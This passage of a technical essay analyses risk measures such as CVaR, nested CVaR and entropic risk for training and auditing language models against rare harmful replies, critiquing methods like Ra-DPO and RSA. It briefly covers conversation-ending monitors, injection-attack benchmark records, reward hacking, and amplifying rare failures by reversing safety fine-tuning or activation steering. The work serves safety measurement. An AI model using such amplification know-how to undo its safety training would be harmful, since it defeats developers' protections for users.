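$$R_t(X) = \frac{1}{\theta}\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\theta X} \mid \text{what the model knows after turn } t\big].$$

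The family includes the average ($\theta = 0$), the worst case ($\theta = \infty$) and risk-seeking versions with negative $\theta$. Only the average and the worst case are coherent. CVaR meets the first two conditions, so it must fail the third. Value-at-risk also fails relevance, because it assigns no risk to a harm with probability below $\alpha$.

The proof starts with a fair coin toss that adds or removes a small loss. The measure assigns the toss some risk, and a suitable $\theta$ makes entropic risk assign it the same amount. The proof then repeats the toss, subtracting that amount from a running total each time. Every toss has the same risk whenever it occurs, by law invariance. Time consistency then implies that the risk of the final total equals its starting value, even if earlier results determine when the tossing stops. The same is true of entropic risk. With small steps and a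 good stopping rule, the final total can follow almost any bounded distribution, so the two measures must agree on every bounded loss.

The original theorem concerned an unlimited number of turns. Beiglböck and colleagues prove it for two, so it rules out every other measure even for a conversation as short as the example. The theorem assumes continuous randomness, which text doesn't supply because its vocabulary is finite, so it may not apply to a particular chatbot. It still applies if a developer wants a measure that works for any set of probabilities.

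Giving up translation invariance allows other measures. Kupper and Schachermayer show that, under technical conditions, these measures have the form $u^{-1}(\mathbb{E}[u(X)])$ for an increasing function $u$. Bensaid, Dumitrescu and colleagues (2026), in *Law-invariant BSDEs and dynamic risk measures*, find a similar family in continuous time, where $u$ can change over time. One measure of this form is the square root of the average squared loss. It gives refusal the lower risk at both points in the example, 0.63 against 1 and then 2 against 3.16. But it ranks losses exactly as the average squared loss does, so adding a constant to every harm score can change the ranking.

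### Does it matter when the outcome becomes clear?

Beiglböck and colleagues relax law invariance instead. Their *adapted law invariance* lets the risk depend on both the distribution of the final loss and when information about it arrives. Combined with relevance, time consistency and a mild continuity condition, it allows any relevant law-invariant measure to be applied at each turn, working backward from the end, and the measure can differ between turns. The overall measure is coherent exactly when the measure at every turn is, so it is coherent if CVaR is used at every turn.

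Suppose three two-turn conversations each have a 1% chance of a final loss of 10. In the first, turn one determines whether the loss will occur. In the second, turn one reveals nothing about the loss. In the third, the user has a 10% chance of becoming hostile in turn one, and the loss then follows with 10% probability. Applying CVaR at the 10% level at both turns gives risks of 1, 1 and 10. Terminal-law invariance would require the same risk for all three, because their final losses have the same distribution.

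Terminal-law invariance seems better suited to judging the total harm of a deployed model. A person who receives dangerous advice is no better off because the danger was predictable earlier in the conversation. An early warning is valuable when it lets the model act, but acting changes the final losses, so their distribution already reflects the benefit. Adapted law invariance also makes the risk depend on what counts as a turn, so splitting one long message into two could change it. It is also harder to estimate, because a developer can get the distribution of final losses directly from logs, but the adapted version requires the distribution of outcomes from each point in a conversation. Long conversations rarely repeat, so the developer would have to sample many continuations from the same point.

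The case for the adapted version is stronger when someone has to make a decision at every turn. A monitor that can end a conversation needs a risk estimate based on what is known at that moment, and its operator may reasonably want each estimate to take later ones into account.

### Committing at the start

A developer who wants to keep CVaR for the final loss can give up time consistency and forbid recalculation, which investment researchers call *pre-commitment*. In *Monotone 2D Integration Scheme for Mean-CVaR Optimization via Fourier-Trained Transition Kernels* (2026), the investor chooses a policy and a CVaR threshold together at the start and then keeps to the policy.

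The method uses the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula for CVaR. For a fixed threshold $v$, the policy has to minimize the average excess loss, $\mathbb{E}[(X-v)_+]$. If $s$ is the loss so far and $L$ is the loss still to come, the best action at each turn minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(s + L - v)_+\big].$$

This is an ordinary average, so one can work backward from the last turn. The state needs to include only the current situation and $s$. One then repeats the calculation for other values of $v$ and keeps the best. According to *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026), Bäuerle and Ott introduced the idea in 2011. Bäuerle and Glauner extended it to spectral measures by replacing the excess with a more general convex function, which must also be found by search. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) applies the idea to rewards learned from human judgments and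 stores a single number, the threshold minus the reward so far.

In the example, the best threshold is 0. At the hostile turn, the average excess is 1 for helping and 2 for refusing, so the model helps, as planned.

Committing to a threshold can make the model less cautious about rare severe outcomes in conversations that have already gone badly. Suppose the best threshold were 5 and the model faced the same choice. With no loss so far, refusing never exceeds the threshold and helping exceeds it by 0.5 on average, so the model refuses. With a loss of 4 so far, refusing exceeds the threshold by 1 and helping exceeds it by 0.9 on average, so the model helps. Once the loss has passed the threshold, the model minimizes only the average of any further loss. Under entropic risk, the loss so far doesn't change the choice, because it multiplies $\mathbb{E}[e^{\theta X}]$ by the same factor whichever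 action the model takes.

The running total is unnecessary when the whole loss arrives at once, as in the stopping problems of *CVaR Deep Optimal Stopping* (2026). A judge that scores only finished transcripts produces this kind of loss, although the model must still use the earlier text to predict the score.

### Training on whole conversations

*Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) notes that the best policy for CVaR generally depends on the history. This is a difficulty for a robot controller whose only input is its current position, but it seems mild for a language model trained once on complete conversations, because the model's input includes the conversation so far. Bäuerle and Glauner also show that a policy using the current state and the loss so far is a special case of a history-dependent policy.

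The argument holds for training. If the developer computes one CVaR over the total losses of complete conversations and uses one threshold for every reply, no training step recalculates the risk partway through a conversation. The model may have to estimate the loss so far, because a separate judge assigns the scores and early messages can drop out of a long context, but training gives it no incentive to reverse its plan.

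Dong and colleagues train on whole episodes in this way, applying entropic risk once to each sequence of tool calls. In one of their benchmarks, CAPE-Bench, a hidden fact determines whether the requested action is a violation. When the action was a violation, Qwen3-8B caused harm in 31.2% of episodes before training and in none afterward. OLMo-3-7B's rate fell only from 34.4% to 27.9%. GRPO raised the rate to about 86% for both models.

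Their method, however, lets $\theta$ vary on the original reward scale, because it divides rewards by the standard deviation within each group of attempts before applying a risk parameter of 2 in absolute value. If 1% of attempts have a loss of 10 and the rest have none, the standard deviation is about 1 and $\theta$ is about 2. If the attempts began at the hostile turn, where helping has a 10% chance of that loss, the standard deviation would be 3 and $\theta$ would be 0.67. Starting all attempts at the beginning of the conversation avoids this inconsistency, but the method wouldn't be time-consistent if someone restarted it midway.

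### Where the reversal comes back

The reversal can reappear in testing even when training avoids it. An auditor who computes CVaR at the 10% level on only hostile conversations will find a risk of 10 for a model that helps and 2 for one that refuses. The auditor and the developer could disagree about which model is safer even if they use the same measure, tail fraction and harm scores.

Turn-by-turn training is a more common cause of reversal. In the single-turn experiments of *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), the policy writes one reply to a stored conversation history and a reward model scores it. If a developer applied CVaR to the outcomes that could follow each stored history, training would favor refusal at the hostile turn, although CVaR over whole conversations favors helping. The paper's multi-turn version averages the scores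 of all the replies in a conversation. If those scores measured harm, averaging would dilute the effect of a single severe reply.

Developers have practical reasons for training from the middle of conversations. *Need-Aware Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Emotionally Intelligent LLM Agents* (2026) compares complete dialogues with short simulations restarted at each turn, using the same total number of turns. The restarted simulations worked better, probably because a score for the whole dialogue doesn't show which reply was responsible for it. Simulating two turns ahead gave the best results. Restarting is fine for an average reward, but a CVaR computed over the restarted simulations would be the one recalculated during the conversation.

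Learned value estimates cause a similar problem. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025) uses single-turn training to carry out multi-turn training, and defines the value of a history as the expected return from that point on. Expected values can be combined across turns because the average of later averages is the overall average, but CVaRs at a fixed tail fraction can't be combined this way. Tracking the changed tail fractions doesn't fully solve the problem. Researchers had claimed that a backward calculation based on them finds the best policy, but *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* reports that later work refuted the claim. A value network could instead predict the average excess over the original threshold, with the loss so far as an input.

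The reversal does the most damage in agents that replan at every step. Suppose that helping a hostile user requires some preparation at the start of every conversation, which always adds a loss of 0.5. Preparing and helping has a CVaR of 1.5, lower than the 2 for refusing, so the agent prepares. When a user turns hostile, the agent recalculates and refuses. Its loss is then 2.5 with hostile users and 0.5 with everyone else. If it had planned to refuse from the beginning, the losses would have been 2 and 0, so replanning has left it worse off in every conversation.

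## Applying a risk measure at every turn or token

The agent that replanned lost out because its first decision took no account of how it would judge risk later. A *nested* risk measure prevents this by working backward from the end of the conversation. Suppose a conversation has $n$ turns and a total loss of $X$. Let $\rho_t$ be a risk measure, such as CVaR at the 10% level, computed from the probabilities of what could happen in the next turn, given the conversation up to turn $t$. The nested risk is

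$$R_n(X) = X, \qquad R_t(X) = \rho_t\big(R_{t+1}(X)\big).$$

At each turn, the risk at the next turn takes the place of the final loss.

The measure is time-consistent by construction, meaning that $R_t(X) = R_t(R_{t+1}(X))$. The amount $R_{t+1}(X)$ is known by turn $t+1$, and CVaR leaves a known amount unchanged, as does any translation-invariant measure that assigns zero risk to a zero loss. The recursion therefore gives the same value at turn $t+1$, and hence at turn $t$, whether it starts from $X$ or from $R_{t+1}(X)$. In the earlier dialogue with a user who may turn hostile, nested CVaR is 2 for refusing and 10 for helping, both at the start and after the hostile turn.

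### Five escalations in a row

Suppose a conversation ends in a loss of $L$ only if the user escalates five times in a row, and each escalation has a probability of 0.1. The probability of the loss is then one in 100,000. Static CVaR at the 10% level averages the loss over the worst tenth of conversations, which gives $0.00001L/0.1 = 0.0001L$.

Nested CVaR is calculated backward, here starting from the state after the fourth escalation. In that state, the loss is $L$ with probability 0.1. Those cases are exactly the worst 10%, so the risk is $L$. After the third escalation, there is a 10% chance of reaching a state whose risk is $L$, so the risk is again $L$. Repeating this step back to the start gives a nested CVaR of the full $L$.

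If each escalation has probability $p$, nested CVaR is $L\min(1, p/\alpha)^5$:

| Chance of each escalation | Static CVaR, $\alpha = 10\%$ | Nested CVaR, $\alpha = 10\%$ |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $0.0032L$ | $L$ |
| 10% | $0.0001L$ | $L$ |
| 5% | $0.000003L$ | $0.03L$ |
| 1% | $0.000000001L$ | $0.00001L$ |

CVaR at the 10% level can weight an outcome as if it were up to ten times as likely. Applied at each of five successive turns, it can weight a whole conversation as if it were up to 100,000 times as likely.

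The gap between static and nested CVaR widens in longer conversations. If each of 50 turns has an independent 10% chance of a loss of 1, the average total is 5 and static CVaR at the 10% level is about 9. Nested CVaR is 50, the loss if every turn goes wrong. Entropic risk with a fixed $\theta$ has no such gap, because applying it at every turn gives the same result as applying it once to the total loss. For the five escalations with $L = 1{,}000$ and $\theta = 0.01$, it is about 20 either way.

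In *RA-PbRL*, Zhao, Aguilar Escamill and colleagues (2024) describe nested measures as more conservative than static ones, which is often but not always true. In the earlier example with two kinds of conversation, static CVaR is 12.5 at the start but 10 once the kind is known, so nested CVaR is only 10.

The higher figure in the escalation example can reasonably be defended, because the probability of 0.1 describes a typical user, while an attacker who wants the harmful result will escalate every time. Nested CVaR bounds the average loss for any population of users in which no message is more than ten times as likely, at any point in the conversation, as the developer estimated. Static CVaR allows only a tenfold increase in the probability of the whole conversation, and a persistent attacker would exceed that limit by the second turn.

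### The effect on refusals

Suppose $L = 1{,}000$ and a refusal at any turn has a loss of 1. The model could refuse everyone at the start, or help until the fourth escalation and refuse then. The second plan refuses only one user in 10,000. Static CVaR at the 10% level is 1 for the first plan and 0.001 for the second. Nested CVaR is 1 for both because it treats the four escalations as if they were certain. If refusing late were even slightly worse than refusing early, perhaps because the user had already learned something, minimizing nested CVaR would mean refusing everyone at the start unless helpfulness were rewarded separately.

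A developer could use a larger tail fraction at each turn. With five turns, a fraction of $0.1^{1/5}$, or about 63%, lowers the nested risk of the five escalations to $0.0001L$, the same as static CVaR at 10%. But this setting is too lenient when the loss depends on a single turn. A 10% chance of a loss of $L$ in one turn would have a nested risk of only $0.16L$, compared with a static CVaR of $L$. The developer would also need to know the conversation's length in advance.

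Estimating $\alpha$ from people's choices doesn't settle the matter either. Liu and colleagues mention research that does this by fitting a CVaR model to sequences of choices. The estimate would depend on whether the model was static or nested, because the same caution over five escalations could give an $\alpha$ of 10% under a static model and 63% under a nested one.

### What preference data leaves out

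In preference-based reinforcement learning, a person compares two complete episodes and picks the better one. Zhao and colleagues assume that the chance of preferring an episode depends only on the difference between the two total rewards. Two policies with the same distribution of total reward will then win equally often against any opponent, but nested CVaR can still rank one above the other.

For example, the earlier two-turn conversations each had a 1% chance of a loss of 10, but their nested CVaR was 1 or 10 depending on what the first turn revealed. Comparing final outcomes would not reveal this difference, no matter how many comparisons were made.

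Two policies can have the same static CVaR but different nested CVaRs. Zhao and colleagues give an example in which static CVaR over the worst 20% of rewards is 0.41 for both policies, while nested CVaR is 0.33 for one and 0.36 for the other. The rewards they list do not produce these values (for the first policy, both measures come to 0.3).

Their algorithm avoids the problem because it observes the whole episode. It estimates the reward from people's preferences and the transition probabilities from the episodes, which together are enough to calculate nested CVaR. They also prove that it doesn't matter how the total reward is divided among the steps. For a chatbot, the equivalent of the transition probabilities would be a model of how users respond to each reply, which a dataset of prompts with two stored replies each does not contain.

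Learning a nested objective can also take longer. Zhao and colleagues bound the *regret*, the total shortfall compared with always using the best policy. For nested measures, their bound includes one divided by the square root of the smallest nonzero probability of reaching any state. In the escalation example, the state after four escalations has a probability of one in 10,000, so this factor is at least 100. They prove that such a factor is unavoidable for some problems, though their bound for static measures does not include it. They tested their algorithm on a problem with four states and on a simulated running robot, so its performance on text is unknown.

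### Risk over tokens

Two methods for language models start from a nested recursion in which each token is a step. Written for costs, with $s_t$ for the text so far and $a_t$ for the next token, it is

$$Q(s_t,a_t) = C(s_t,a_t) + \Phi\big(V(s_{t+1})\big), \qquad V(s_t) = \mathbb{E}_{a_t \sim \pi}\big[Q(s_t,a_t)\big],$$

where $C$ is the cost of a step and $\Phi$ is the risk measure. In Zhao and colleagues' setting, the next state is random, so $\Phi$ has a distribution to work on. In a language model, $s_{t+1}$ is simply $s_t$ with the token $a_t$ added. $V(s_{t+1})$ is then a single number, which $\Phi$ leaves unchanged, and the recursion gives the ordinary average cost. Taken literally, it makes no difference whether $\Phi$ is CVaR, entropic risk or the average.

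$\Phi$ has to replace the average over the model's own tokens to have an effect within a reply. Nested CVaR would then be extremely strict, because it would be at least as high as the loss of the worst reply in which every token has a probability of $\alpha$ or more, however unlikely that reply is as a whole. It would also depend on how the model divides words into tokens. Suppose a word with a probability of 1% leads to a loss of $L$, and all other words lead to no loss. At $\alpha = 10\%$, the nested CVaR is $0.1L$ if the word is one token, and $L$ if it is two tokens with a probability of 10% each.

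The users' messages are a more natural source of randomness, but neither of the two methods applies its risk measure to them.

### Ra-DPO and drift from the reference model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of replies without a separate reward model. For a preferred reply $y_w$ and a rejected reply $y_l$, it minimizes $-\log \sigma(u)$, where $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$ and

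$$u = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}.$$

The risk-aware version by Zhang and colleagues, Ra-DPO, adds a *sequential risk ratio* for each reply:

$$D(x,y) = \sum_t \Phi_{z \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\left(\log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi(z \mid x, y_{<t})}\right).$$

Here $y_{<t}$ is the stored reply before token $t$, and $z$ is a possible next token drawn from the reference model. If $\Phi$ is the average, each term is a KL divergence, and the method reduces to an earlier one called TDPO. The two versions of Ra-DPO have the losses

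$$\mathcal{L}_1 = -\mathbb{E}\log\sigma\big(u - \beta D(x,y_l) + \beta D(x,y_w)\big),$$

$$\mathcal{L}_2 = -\mathbb{E}\log\sigma\big(u - c\,[\beta D(x,y_l) - \mathrm{sg}(\beta D(x,y_w))]\big),$$

where $c$ is a weight and $\mathrm{sg}$ means that training treats the term as a constant.

The randomness in $D$ comes from the reference model's choice of token. Partway through, the derivation replaces the value of a state, which is already an average over next tokens, with the value of one randomly drawn token. The final formula sums separate one-token risks along a stored reply, without backward recursion, so it isn't extremely conservative like nested CVaR.

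Ra-DPO's risk term also contains no measure of harm. Both versions discourage drift from the reference model along rejected replies, and the first version rewards drift along preferred ones. With CVaR, the penalty can even discourage the removal of a rare harmful token. Suppose the reference model gives such a token a probability of 1% at some point in a rejected reply, and training cuts this to 0.01%. The KL divergence at that point is only 0.036. But by the paper's definition of CVaR, the strictest setting averages the largest 1% of the log ratios, which gives $\log 100$, or 4.6. In this example, the CVaR penalty for removing the harmful token is therefore more than 100 times the KL penalty. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that Ra-DPO may not be fully effective against harmful or toxic content, because they designed it to preserve the reference model's abilities.

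Ra-DPO drifted less than TDPO on Anthropic's dialogues. This is partly to be expected, because CVaR is never smaller than the average, so the same weight $c$ produces a larger penalty. Both methods picked the preferred reply only about 53% to 59% of the time in these comparisons, where guessing would give 50%.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the trained models on AlpacaEval, in which a judge compares two models' replies to a set of general instructions. Its length-controlled win rate adjusts for judges' tendency to favor longer replies.

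| Method | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 51.1 ± 1.9% | 44.7 ± 0.4% |
| TDPO, second version | 52.2 ± 1.6% | 52.2 ± 0.5% |
| Ra-DPO, first version | 53.5 ± 1.8% | 53.9 ± 0.5% |
| Ra-DPO, second version | 52.1 ± 1.8% | 55.7 ± 0.5% |

The paper identifies the opponent inconsistently, as GPT-4 Turbo (the November 2023 preview) in the table's caption and as a 12-billion-parameter OpenAssistant model based on Pythia in the description of the experiment. The OpenAssistant model is far more plausible, because the models under test had at most 2.8 billion parameters and would be unlikely to beat GPT-4 Turbo half the time. Ra-DPO's second version leads TDPO's by 3.5 points after the length adjustment, but not before it. The test measures general quality, so it provides no evidence about rare severe replies.

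### Risk-aware Stepwise Alignment

The same group later addressed harm more directly in *Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization via Risk-aware Stepwise Alignment* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025). Their method, Risk-aware Stepwise Alignment (RSA), builds on SACPO, a method by Wachi and colleagues that trains a model first for helpfulness and then for safety. RSA applies the nested recursion to both rewards and costs. Its safety step uses the second Ra-DPO loss on pairs labeled for harmlessness, with the helpful model from the first step as the reference.

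Harm therefore affects training through the labels, and the risk measure again covers only drift, here from a model that has had no safety training. A stronger penalty on drift may preserve some of that model's unsafe behavior. As written, the cost recursion again gives the ordinary average cost. The formula for the best policy also lacks a minus sign, so it makes costly tokens more likely, although an earlier line of the proof has the correct sign. The training loss doesn't use that formula directly, and the trained models did become safer.

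The main experiment started from Alpaca-7B and used about 27,000 pairs from the Safe RLHF project. DeepSeek-R1 judged replies to 129 ordinary prompts for helpfulness and to 83 hostile prompts for harmlessness. Its comparisons gave each model an Elo rating, with the starting model at 1,000. In one variant of each method, the researchers averaged the weights of a helpful model and a very cautious one. SACPO's safest merged model scored 1,471 for harmlessness, compared with 1,443 for RSA's. RSA did better on helpfulness, where its best merged model scored 1,323 and SACPO's scored 1,194.

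Zhang and colleagues say that RSA significantly suppresses low-probability, high-impact responses. Their evidence is box plots in which RSA's harmlessness scores vary less than those of other models in eight categories of harm. The plots cover 83 prompts, or about ten per category. If a model gave a disastrous reply one time in a thousand, there would be an 8% chance of seeing at least one such reply after sampling each prompt once. The paper doesn't report the CVaR of the harm scores or any repeated sampling from the same prompt.

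The multi-turn test used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and R-Judge, a benchmark of 569 recorded interactions. It measured how often a model detects unsafe records of other conversations, not how the model behaves over many turns of its own. The table gives the results for records involving injection attacks, in which an attacker plants instructions in the text an AI agent reads. F1 combines the share of unsafe records that a model flags with the share of its flags that are correct.

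| Method | Unsafe records flagged | Safe records passed | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 64.0% | 39.7% | 56.0% |
| SACPO | 83.0% | 22.9% | 62.5% |
| RSA, entropic | 91.0% | 30.8% | 68.7% |
| RSA, CVaR | 81.0% | 49.1% | 68.8% |
| Flagging every record | 100% | 0% | 65.1% |

The last row is calculated from the 200 unsafe and 214 safe records that the published percentages imply. Flagging every record would give a higher F1 than SACPO or the starting model, and RSA beats that score by less than four points. The CVaR version distinguishes safe from unsafe records better than the others, with 64% of its judgments correct compared with 52% for SACPO, but it still flags about half of the safe records.

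## How many samples a tail needs

Rare severe outputs are as easy to miss in training as in testing, because each update must estimate the risk measure or its gradient from a single batch of replies.

### The error in an estimated CVaR

To estimate CVaR, we draw $n$ losses and average the worst fraction $\alpha$. This is nearly the same as averaging $v + (X-v)_+/\alpha$ over the sample with $v$ fixed at the true value-at-risk, because a small error in $v$ has no first-order effect. The variance of the estimate is therefore about $\mathrm{Var}[(X-v)_+]/(\alpha^2 n)$, which works out to

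$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X \text{ in the tail}) + (1-\alpha)\,(\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha - \mathrm{VaR}_\alpha)^2}{\alpha n}.$$

For policy A at $\alpha = 1\%$, a tenth of the tail has a loss of 1,000 and the rest has none, so the variance within the tail is 90,000. CVaR is 100 and value-at-risk is 0, so the second term is 9,900. With 10,000 samples, the variance of the CVaR estimate is $99{,}900/100 = 999$, so the estimate of 100 has a standard error of about 32.

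10,000 samples contain about ten disasters, give or take three, and each one adds 10 to the CVaR estimate. The average loss depends on the same count, so it has the same relative error (1 ± 0.32). Raising $\alpha$ to 10% doesn't reduce this error, because the estimate becomes 10 ± 3.2. A larger $\alpha$ steadies the estimate only if common outcomes fill the tail. Estimating policy A's CVaR to within about 10% would take about 100 disasters, or 100,000 samples.

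Training batches are much smaller. A batch of 512 replies has a 60% chance of containing no disaster, in which case the estimate is 0. If it contains one, the estimate is 195.

Estimates of CVaR also tend to be too low. Each estimate is the minimum of the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula for one sample, and the average of these minima cannot exceed the minimum of the formula's average. For policy A at $\alpha = 0.1\%$, the tail consists entirely of disasters, so extra disasters can't raise the estimate above 1,000, but too few will lower it. With 10,000 samples, the estimate averages about 875.

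### Entropic risk and unbounded weights

For entropic risk, the estimate depends mostly on the largest loss in the sample. If that loss is $m$, the estimate must lie between $m - \log(n)/\theta$ and $m$. With $\theta = 0.1$ and 10,000 samples, the estimate is within about 92 of the largest loss, whatever the other 9,999 losses are.

At $\theta = 0.01$, policy A's entropic risk is 314, and estimating it from 10,000 samples gives a standard error of about 30. With a batch of 512, the estimate is 0 if the batch contains no disaster and 378 if it contains one. Across batches, the estimate averages about 159, roughly half the true value, because the logarithm is concave.

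Outcomes that the sample misses can cause larger errors. If policy A had an additional one-in-a-million chance of a loss of 2,000, its CVaR at the 1% level would rise from 100 to 100.2, but its entropic risk would nearly double, from 314 to 623. A sample of 10,000 would have a 99% chance of missing the new outcome, and a standard error calculated from that sample would not reflect the missing risk.

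For spectral measures, the error depends on the largest weight. Mehta, Roulet and colleagues (2022), in *Stochastic Optimization for Spectral Risk Measures*, prove that if no weight exceeds $W$, the mean squared error is at most

$$\frac{4W^2}{n}\left(\frac{p}{p-2}\right)^2 \mathbb{E}\big[|X|^p\big]^{2/p}$$

for any $p > 2$ for which the last average is finite. For CVaR, $W = 1/\alpha$. Wang weights have no upper limit, so the bound does not cover them.

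Under the Wang measure with $\lambda = 1$, a loss of a million with a probability of one in a million has a risk of 87. A sample of 10,000 will almost always give an estimate of 0, but if the loss appears once, the estimate is about 3,270. Over many such samples, the estimates average about 33, so estimation removes most of the extra weight that the measure gives to very rare events.

### Small batches train on a milder measure

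Small batches also change what training minimizes. In a batch of ten replies, the worst 1% is a tenth of one reply, so the estimated CVaR is the largest loss in the batch. Its average over many batches is the expected largest loss among ten replies, which is the spectral measure with power weights and $\lambda = 9$. For policy A, this measure is 9.96, while the 1% CVaR is 100. A developer who sets $\alpha$ to 1% but uses batches of ten is therefore minimizing a measure that gives much less weight to rare severe losses, and longer training will not correct this.

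Mehta and colleagues bound the effect for convex losses on a fixed training set. After $T$ steps, the gap between the trained model's risk and the lowest possible risk is at most a term that shrinks roughly as $1/T$, plus

$$2\,C_s B\,\frac{n-m}{n}.$$

Here $n$ is the size of the training set, $m$ is the batch size, $B$ is the largest spread between the best and worst losses, and $C_s$ is the largest difference between any weight and 1. For CVaR at the 1% level, $C_s = 99$. The extra term disappears only when every batch contains the whole training set.

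A correction called LSVRG sorts the losses of the whole training set from time to time and uses the resulting ranks to weight individual examples until the next sort. It reaches the true minimum while calculating only a fixed number of gradients per step.

A language model's replies change with every update, so there is no fixed set to sort. The nearest equivalent for CVaR is keeping the threshold $v$ from one batch to the next. With $v$ fixed, a batch of any size gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient. The developer can set $v$ from thousands of recent replies even if each update uses only a few dozen. This reduces the bias but not the noise, because most batches of 512 would still contain no disaster.

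### Which measures a network can learn

A network that predicts the threshold for each prompt learns by minimizing a loss function, usually with only a few replies per prompt. Not every risk measure can be learned this way. Statisticians call a measure *elicitable* if some function $S(r,x)$ of a prediction $r$ and an observed loss $x$ has its smallest average exactly when $r$ is the measure's true value. Squared error is such a function for the mean, and the Itakura–Saito loss is one for entropic risk. For value-at-risk, $r + (x-r)_+/\alpha$ works as long as only one threshold leaves a fraction $\alpha$ of losses above it.

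Gneiting showed in 2011 that CVaR is not elicitable. The earlier example with two kinds of conversation shows why. Each kind had a CVaR of 10 at the 10% level, but an equal mixture of the two had a CVaR of 12.5. If a suitable score existed, a prediction of 10 would minimize its average for each kind, and so also for the mixture, where the correct prediction is 12.5.

The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula is not a counterexample, because the $v$ that minimizes it is the value-at-risk and not CVaR.

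Fissler and Ziegel proved in 2016 that value-at-risk and CVaR are elicitable as a pair. When CVaR is positive, one suitable score for a predicted threshold $v$ and a predicted CVaR $e > 0$ is

$$S(v,e,x) = \frac{1}{e}\Big(v + \frac{(x-v)_+}{\alpha}\Big) + \log e.$$

For any $e$, the average is smallest when $v$ is the value-at-risk. That leaves $\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha/e + \log e$, which is smallest when $e = \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha$.

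This is why the threshold network in Liu and colleagues' risk-conditioned method, which predicts value-at-risk, can learn from replies to many different prompts even though it never has enough replies to one prompt to locate the tail directly. A network that predicted only CVaR would have no valid loss function to minimize. For the same reason, an audit can't use observed losses to rank two CVaR forecasts fairly unless the forecasters also state their thresholds.

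Elicitability doesn't remove the need for data. At $\alpha = 0.01$, each reply above the threshold pushes the prediction up 99 times as hard as each reply below pushes it down, and a batch of 256 replies would contain only two or three above it. Liu and colleagues show that the error in their gradient estimates shrinks on the order of $1/(BN) + 1/B$, where $B$ is the number of prompts and $N$ is the number of replies to each, so beyond some point only more prompts will help.

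### How the cost grows with θ and the horizon

Finding a good policy is harder than measuring the risk of a given one. For entropic risk applied at every step, recent work has established how many samples this takes in problems with $S$ states and $A$ actions. Each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, discounted by a factor of $\gamma$ per step, which gives an effective horizon of $H = 1/(1-\gamma)$ steps. The learner can query a simulator from any state. The table shows how many samples the learner needs to estimate the value of every action to within $\varepsilon$, up to constants and logarithmic factors.

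| Objective | Enough samples | Samples needed in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward | $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ | $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Entropic risk, first bounds | $SAH^2e^{2\theta H}/(\theta^2\varepsilon^2)$ | $SAe^{\theta H}/(\theta^2\varepsilon^2)$ |
| Entropic risk, improved bound | $SAH^2e^{\theta H}/(\theta^2\varepsilon^2)$ | the same |

*Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* (Mortensen and Talebi, 2026) gives the first sample bounds for entropic risk. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi, 2026) improves them and settles the exponential part of the growth in sample size. With $\theta = 1$ and a horizon of 10, the exponential factor is about 22,000, compared with 485 million in the earlier upper bound. Doubling the horizon to 20 raises the new factor to 485 million. With $\theta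 = 0.1$ and a horizon of 10, it is 2.7.

The number of samples needed grows exponentially because an outcome with a loss of $L$ starts to affect entropic risk noticeably once its probability is around $e^{-\theta L}$, and finding such an outcome takes around $e^{\theta L}$ samples. In these problems the total discounted reward can vary by at most $H$, so the exponent is $\theta H$. For a loss of 1,000 and $\theta = 0.01$, the exponent is 10, so outcomes with a probability of about one in 22,000 noticeably affect the risk.

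*Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk* (Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi, 2026) proves that this exponential growth in the number of samples is also unavoidable when learning from a fixed dataset. The number grows further if the data rarely cover the situations that the best policy would reach, which is likely when a developer trains a cautious model on an incautious model's logs.

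All these results are for the worst case and treat every state separately. A language model generalizes between similar prompts, so the formulas show how quickly the number of samples needed can grow but don't predict how many a training run will need.

### Sampling from a more harmful model

Most replies in a direct sample are harmless and reveal little about the tail. *Importance sampling* draws replies from a *proposal* model $q$ that produces harm more often, and then corrects for the changed probabilities:

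$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[f(Y)] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x)}{q(y_i \mid x)}\,f(y_i), \qquad y_i \sim q(\cdot \mid x).$$

Here $f$ can be a yes-or-no harm label or the excess loss in the CVaR formula. If a proposal produced policy A's disaster half the time, each disaster would have a weight of $0.001/0.5 = 0.002$. A thousand samples would then give a CVaR estimate of 100 ± 3, compared with 100 ± 100 from direct sampling. Greenberg and colleagues' cross-entropy sampler uses the same correction, but it changes the conditions an agent faces. A proposal model can also make a rare reply to an ordinary prompt more common.

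Angell and colleagues build the proposal distribution with *activation steering*. They subtract a model's average internal activations on safe examples from those on unsafe ones, then add a multiple of the difference to the model's activations as it writes. To keep the importance weights moderate, they mix the steered model's token probabilities with the original's, or switch back to the original after a few tokens. With 500 samples per prompt, they can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000, using 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct counting.

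Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, get their proposal from the fine-tuning itself. If safety training made a failure rare, reversing the change in token probabilities should make it common again:

$$\log \pi_k = \log \pi_{\text{before}} + k\,(\log \pi_{\text{before}} - \log \pi_{\text{after}}) + \text{constant}.$$

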